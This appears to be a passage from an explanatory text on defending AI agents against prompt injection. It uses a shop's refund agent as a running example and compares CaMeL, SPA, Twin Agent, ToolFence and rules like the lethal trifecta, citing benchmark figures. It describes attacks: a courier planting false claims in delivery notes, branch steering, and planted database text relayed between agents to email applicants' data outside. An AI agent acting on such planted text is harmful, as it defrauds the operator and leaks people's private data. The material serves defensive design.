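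A typed template lets the shop control the prompt at the start of a run, but the first lookup can add text that someone else wrote. Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute extend the shop's control to the rest of the run, because the agent chooses its actions while its context still contains only the shop's text. The dual LLM pattern does this too, as long as the privileged model handles the variables without seeing their contents. With an action selector, the shop decides which actions are available, but the customer still chooses among them. Map-reduce and context minimisation mostly restrict what text reaches a model, much as typed fields do.

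A fixed plan is only as trustworthy as the request it is based on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute doesn't stop an injection in the user's prompt. If the refund agent planned from a customer's chat message, the customer could argue for a bad plan. With the chat closed, the planner works from a request the shop wrote, and fixing the plan stops the courier's notes from changing it later.

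### A refund under CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed separating the two models. Two years later, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which combines this separation with a written program and fixes a flaw in Willison's design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the flaw with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

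CaMeL therefore records where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two tags on each value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. The shop writes policies, short functions that allow or deny a tool call based on the call and its tags.

Suppose the driver's friend claims a refund on the $900 coffee machine, and the shop requires photographs for anything over $200. The shop's software writes the request from the web form, and the run goes like this:

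1. The privileged model reads the request, the refund rules and the tool descriptions, and writes a program:

```
order  = get_order(5512)
notes  = get_courier_notes(order)
damage = ask_quarantined("Does the courier report damage?", notes)
if order.price > 200 and not has_photos(order):
    pass_to_staff(order)
elif damage == "yes":
    refund(order.card, order.price)
else:
    pass_to_staff(order)
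```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes, stores them in a variable and tags them with the courier as their source. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and answers yes or no. The interpreter rejects any other answer, and tags this one with the courier as well, because it depends on the notes.
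4. Before any refund, the interpreter runs the shop's policy. Here the policy requires the card and the amount to come from the shop's own order record.

The driver's forged exemption from photographs has no effect. The privileged model had finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched his note. Even if the note gives the driver full control of the quarantined model, the most he can get from it is a "yes". The claim still goes to an employee because the friend sent no photographs.

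But if the driver falsely writes that he dropped a $150 lamp, the quarantined model correctly reads the note as reporting damage, and the shop issues the refund. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering, because the untrusted text can't add a path to the program but can determine which existing path it takes. A policy that checks only the card and the amount allows the refund because both are correct. A typed form can't prevent this fraud either, and the remedies are the same, such as counting how often one driver's parcels are reported broken.

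If the shop also asks the quarantined model for a sentence about the delivery to put in the daily report, the driver can choose what that sentence says. CaMeL can tag the sentence as his, but somebody has to write a policy for handling it. The CaMeL paper says, in a passage Willison quotes, that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and maintain these policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which uses a formally verified interpreter for a similar purpose, reports further holes in how CaMeL tracks information.

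### What CaMeL costs

Several research groups have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own systems. The table gives results from Hu and colleagues, who built Twin Agent, and from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026).

| Rerun by | Model | Ordinary tasks completed: without, with CaMeL | Attack success: without, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9%, 30.9% | 41.5%, 0.0% |
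| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3%, 43.1% | 21.2%, 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8%, 37.1% | 15.5%, 0.0% |

In another rerun, for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues let the privileged model try three times to write a working program, instead of the usual ten, and say this explains the difference between their 30.9% and the roughly 35% that CaMeL's creators reported.

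These zeros rest on the design, as those of Jacob and colleagues did, since the attacker's text never reaches the model that plans.

Much of the lost usefulness comes from the privileged model having to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Because of this, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. The loss is smaller for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, five models lost an average of 21.6 percentage points when every agent ran CaMeL, but the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4.

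CaMeL is also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the split roughly doubles the number of model calls, and suggests storing plans known to be safe and using simple parsers for structured text. In its internal tests, the two together cut the delay by up to half. Stored plans would suit a refund agent well, since most claims need the same program.

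Asking for a new plan during the run uses far more tokens than planning once. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a screen. A version of CaMeL that planned once used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while another system that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

### When untrusted text comes back as an instruction

CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that searches a database and an agent that sends messages. A user asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a request, planted by an attacker, to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

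The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, because neither agent's privileged model saw the planted text. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model read the attacker's words and wrote a plan with an extra email. ServiceNow's agents had a similar weakness, but here every agent in the chain had a defence that worked when the agent was used alone.

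Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving each agent two inputs, a message for instructions and a separate set of variables for data. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. They tested the repair on a version of AgentDojo with several linked agents and 949 attacks per model. Averaged over five models, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and never with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test was too easy to show much about the newest models. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure the effect of the fixed plan alone.

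Stored results can cause the same problem later. If the shop's accounts agent saves the supplier's invoice in its notes on Monday and loads those notes on Tuesday to plan the payment, text planted in the invoice can influence that plan.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results between requests. SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, a security label and a description of what the value is. On Tuesday the planner sees that it has an account number from an invoice, but not the number itself. It writes a complete plan, and ordinary code checks the plan before anything runs. A value s may flow to a destination d only if

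C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

C is how confidential something is, I is how trustworthy it is, and ⊑ means "no higher than". Private data can go only to places cleared for it, and an action can use only data at least as trustworthy as the action requires. A value that depends on several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trustworthiness among them.

SPA applies the rule to decisions as well as to arguments. In the refund program, whether the shop pays for the lamp depends on the driver's report of damage. If the refund tool requires trusted data, SPA rejects the plan, even though the card and the amount came from the shop. This prevents the branch steering that a policy on arguments alone would miss, but it also blocks every honest refund that depends on a driver's note, unless the shop decides to trust those notes for small amounts.

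This strictness makes the agent complete fewer tasks. When Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, turning on the label checks cut completed tasks on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half the runs stopped because a plan passed untrusted data to an action that required more trusted data. On a version of AgentDojo in which a task spans several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

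On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time without the checks and never with them. The difference was small because the attacks were planted instructions, which fixing the plan had already dealt with. The checks are meant for false values and for text that is stored until a later request, and Girrens and Wang say the test barely covered the second. It measured the drawbacks of the checks much better than their benefit.

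SPA can also hide tool descriptions from the planner, which would stop attacks that rely on poisoned descriptions. The planner then invents the tools it needs, and the software looks for real ones that match. The software usually found no match, and the agent completed only 14.1% of its tasks.

### Hints and permissions instead of a fixed plan

A fixed plan suits jobs whose steps are known in advance. But an agent fixing a bug, like a programmer, has to run something, look at the error and decide what to try next. When Hu and colleagues gave a bug-fixing agent no information from the bug reports, it fixed nothing because it didn't know what was wrong.

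Twin Agent runs two nearly identical agents side by side. The Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and the Safe Agent acts but never sees untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it one short hint about what to do next. The two share most of their context, so the hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent lacks. Code enforces the length limit, and a detector checks each hint for injections.

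With hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of AgentDojo's tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly more than the undefended agent and about twice as many as CaMeL. Stock attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. In the tasks that use Slack, though, the completion rate dropped from 90.5% to 66.7%. On bug fixing, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

An attacker who studied the design did better, because he could always take over the Explore Agent and dictate its hints. This led to the 11 harmful runs out of 232 described earlier. In the refund agent, a hundred characters would be enough to report a cracked water tank, but also to claim that the shop had waived the photographs. Twin Agent's security therefore still depends partly on the Safe Agent's model rejecting such a claim.

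ToolFence checks each tool call the agent makes, without changing the agent's ordinary loop. Before the run, a separate model reads the trusted request and the shop's own descriptions of its tools, then writes a list of permissions. A permission for the refund agent might allow one refund on order 5512, for the amount and to the card in the order record. Ordinary code compares every call with the list. Even if the driver's note misleads the agent's model, a call that pays someone else or issues a second refund fails the check.

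If the agent needs a step that the list omitted, an isolated reviewing model can grant a new permission. Li and colleagues report these attack success rates on Qwen3-max:

| Test | Where the attacker's text is | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
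| AgentLAB | Spread over several records | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

With ToolFence, the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%, and each task took about 10 seconds, compared with 82 for CaMeL. But the lower rows of the table matter for both systems, and CaMeL's perfect score on AgentDojo didn't carry over to the other tests. For tool descriptions, this is probably because the privileged model reads them when it plans.

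Checking the arguments provided most of the protection. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, removing that check raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer instead reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, because the first list of permissions often left out a step the agent needed.

Attackers can also exploit the reviewer. On AgentLAB, they spread their text over several records until a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer sometimes granted more than it should have. They had prepared these texts in advance without tailoring them to ToolFence, so an attacker who knew about the reviewer might well do better.

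A permission also has to include the shop's conditions, such as requiring photographs. Otherwise, if ToolFence allows a refund on order 5512 and the driver's note causes the model to skip the photographs, the amount and the card will still be right.

### Rules about combinations

Most operators won't build an interpreter, but they can use simpler rules to identify dangerous agents. One rule, Willison's lethal trifecta, is that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out can leak the private data to whoever wrote the text. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack.

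The refund agent has all three: it reads customers' orders, reads couriers' notes and sends email. The shop could still let it send email, but only to the address on the order and with wording from a template. Then nothing the driver wrote could make the agent send him another customer's details.

He could still get his friend paid, because a fraudulent refund needs only untrusted text and a payment tool. The trifecta describes data theft. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison discussed in November 2025 alongside *The Attacker Moves Second*, covers more kinds of harm. It says an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If the agent needs all three, a person should supervise it.

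Applying the rule takes some judgement. An agent that reads notes and pays refunds has all three properties if the shop counts the payment system as sensitive, which it should. A shop might count only two because the agent sees no personal data. The rule also applies to each session separately, so an operator who splits the work has to consider what passes between the parts. An agent that reads invoices on Monday and one that pays them on Tuesday each have only two properties, which the rule permits, but the saved account number connects them.

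Both rules are much cruder than CaMeL's tags because they don't distinguish a courier's yes or no from a page of his writing. But a manager can apply them in a few minutes, before anyone writes any code.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that designers should plan for some attacks to succeed. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks now look less like commands and more like the stories con artists tell office workers. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring with a list of tasks that included submitting an employee's details to a "compliance" system. It worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without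 the necessary context.

OpenAI compares the agent to a human clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the clerk now and then, so software caps how much any customer can get back and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a human in its place would have. Meta's support assistant lacked one of these, because its recovery tool didn't check that the email address belonged to the account.

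For the refund agent, this means building restrictions into the tools, such as the rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. The refund tool can also block a second refund for the same order, and the shop can limit the agent's database login to the order in question.

The comparison with a clerk understates one risk. A con artist who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, who may have been warned, but every run of the same agent has the same weaknesses, so a note that works once will probably work again. A limit of $900 per refund therefore does little by itself. The shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds across all runs, and an alert that triggers well below that limit.

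OpenAI applies the same thinking to data by looking for pairs of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. In ChatGPT, a check called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

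### The loss of flexibility

People buy agents to handle jobs that nobody has specified in detail, and all these designs remove some of that ability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this loss and deliberately limit what their agents can do, because they think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Willison admires their honesty but calls the trade-off unpopular.

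The objection is strongest for coding agents and personal assistants, which often have to follow instructions from strangers to do their job. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent logging in to a website that emails it a one-time code with instructions for where to enter it. An agent that could never act on outside instructions couldn't finish logging in.

Strict designs for coding agents also give up a lot. In one, a quarantined model writes a formal description of outside code, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent learns about the code only from this description, which includes no examples or explanations. Willison wonders whether even this is safe, since a 30-character function name could still spell out a destructive command.

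The refund agent would lose much less flexibility. Nearly all claims follow the same few steps, so a programmer could write the refund program once and do without the privileged model. The quarantined model would still read the notes, since that part of the job needs a language model. Before deciding, the shop can count the unusual claims that would still go to an employee. If they are one in fifty, it gives up very little. Flexibility is also less useful in an agent that pays out money, because the shop doesn't want it to find new reasons to pay.

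Operators who find the limits too restrictive will be tempted to add exceptions one at a time. CaMeL's policies and ToolFence's permissions at least keep each exception where someone can review it.

### Approval by habit

Nearly every design here relies on a person when its rules don't settle what to do. CaMeL can ask the user to approve an unfamiliar email address, the Rule of Two calls for supervision, and the refund program passes hard cases to staff.

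People get used to approving permission requests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users accept the vast majority of them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Experts make similar mistakes. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

People get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because approval is nearly always the right decision. If an employee approves 100 refunds a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraudulent one turns up about once every ten working days.

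The shop can improve the odds by asking the employee less often. If software pays small, routine claims within fixed limits and sends only refunds over $200 to the employee, he or she can give each request more attention.

Ordinary software should also control what the employee sees on the approval screen. If the screen shows the agent's summary, that summary may repeat the driver's wording and make the refund for the coffee machine look like routine damage. The software can instead use the shop's records to show the payee, the amount and that the photographs are missing, with the driver's note underneath, under his name. This gives the employee a reason to pause before approving the refund.
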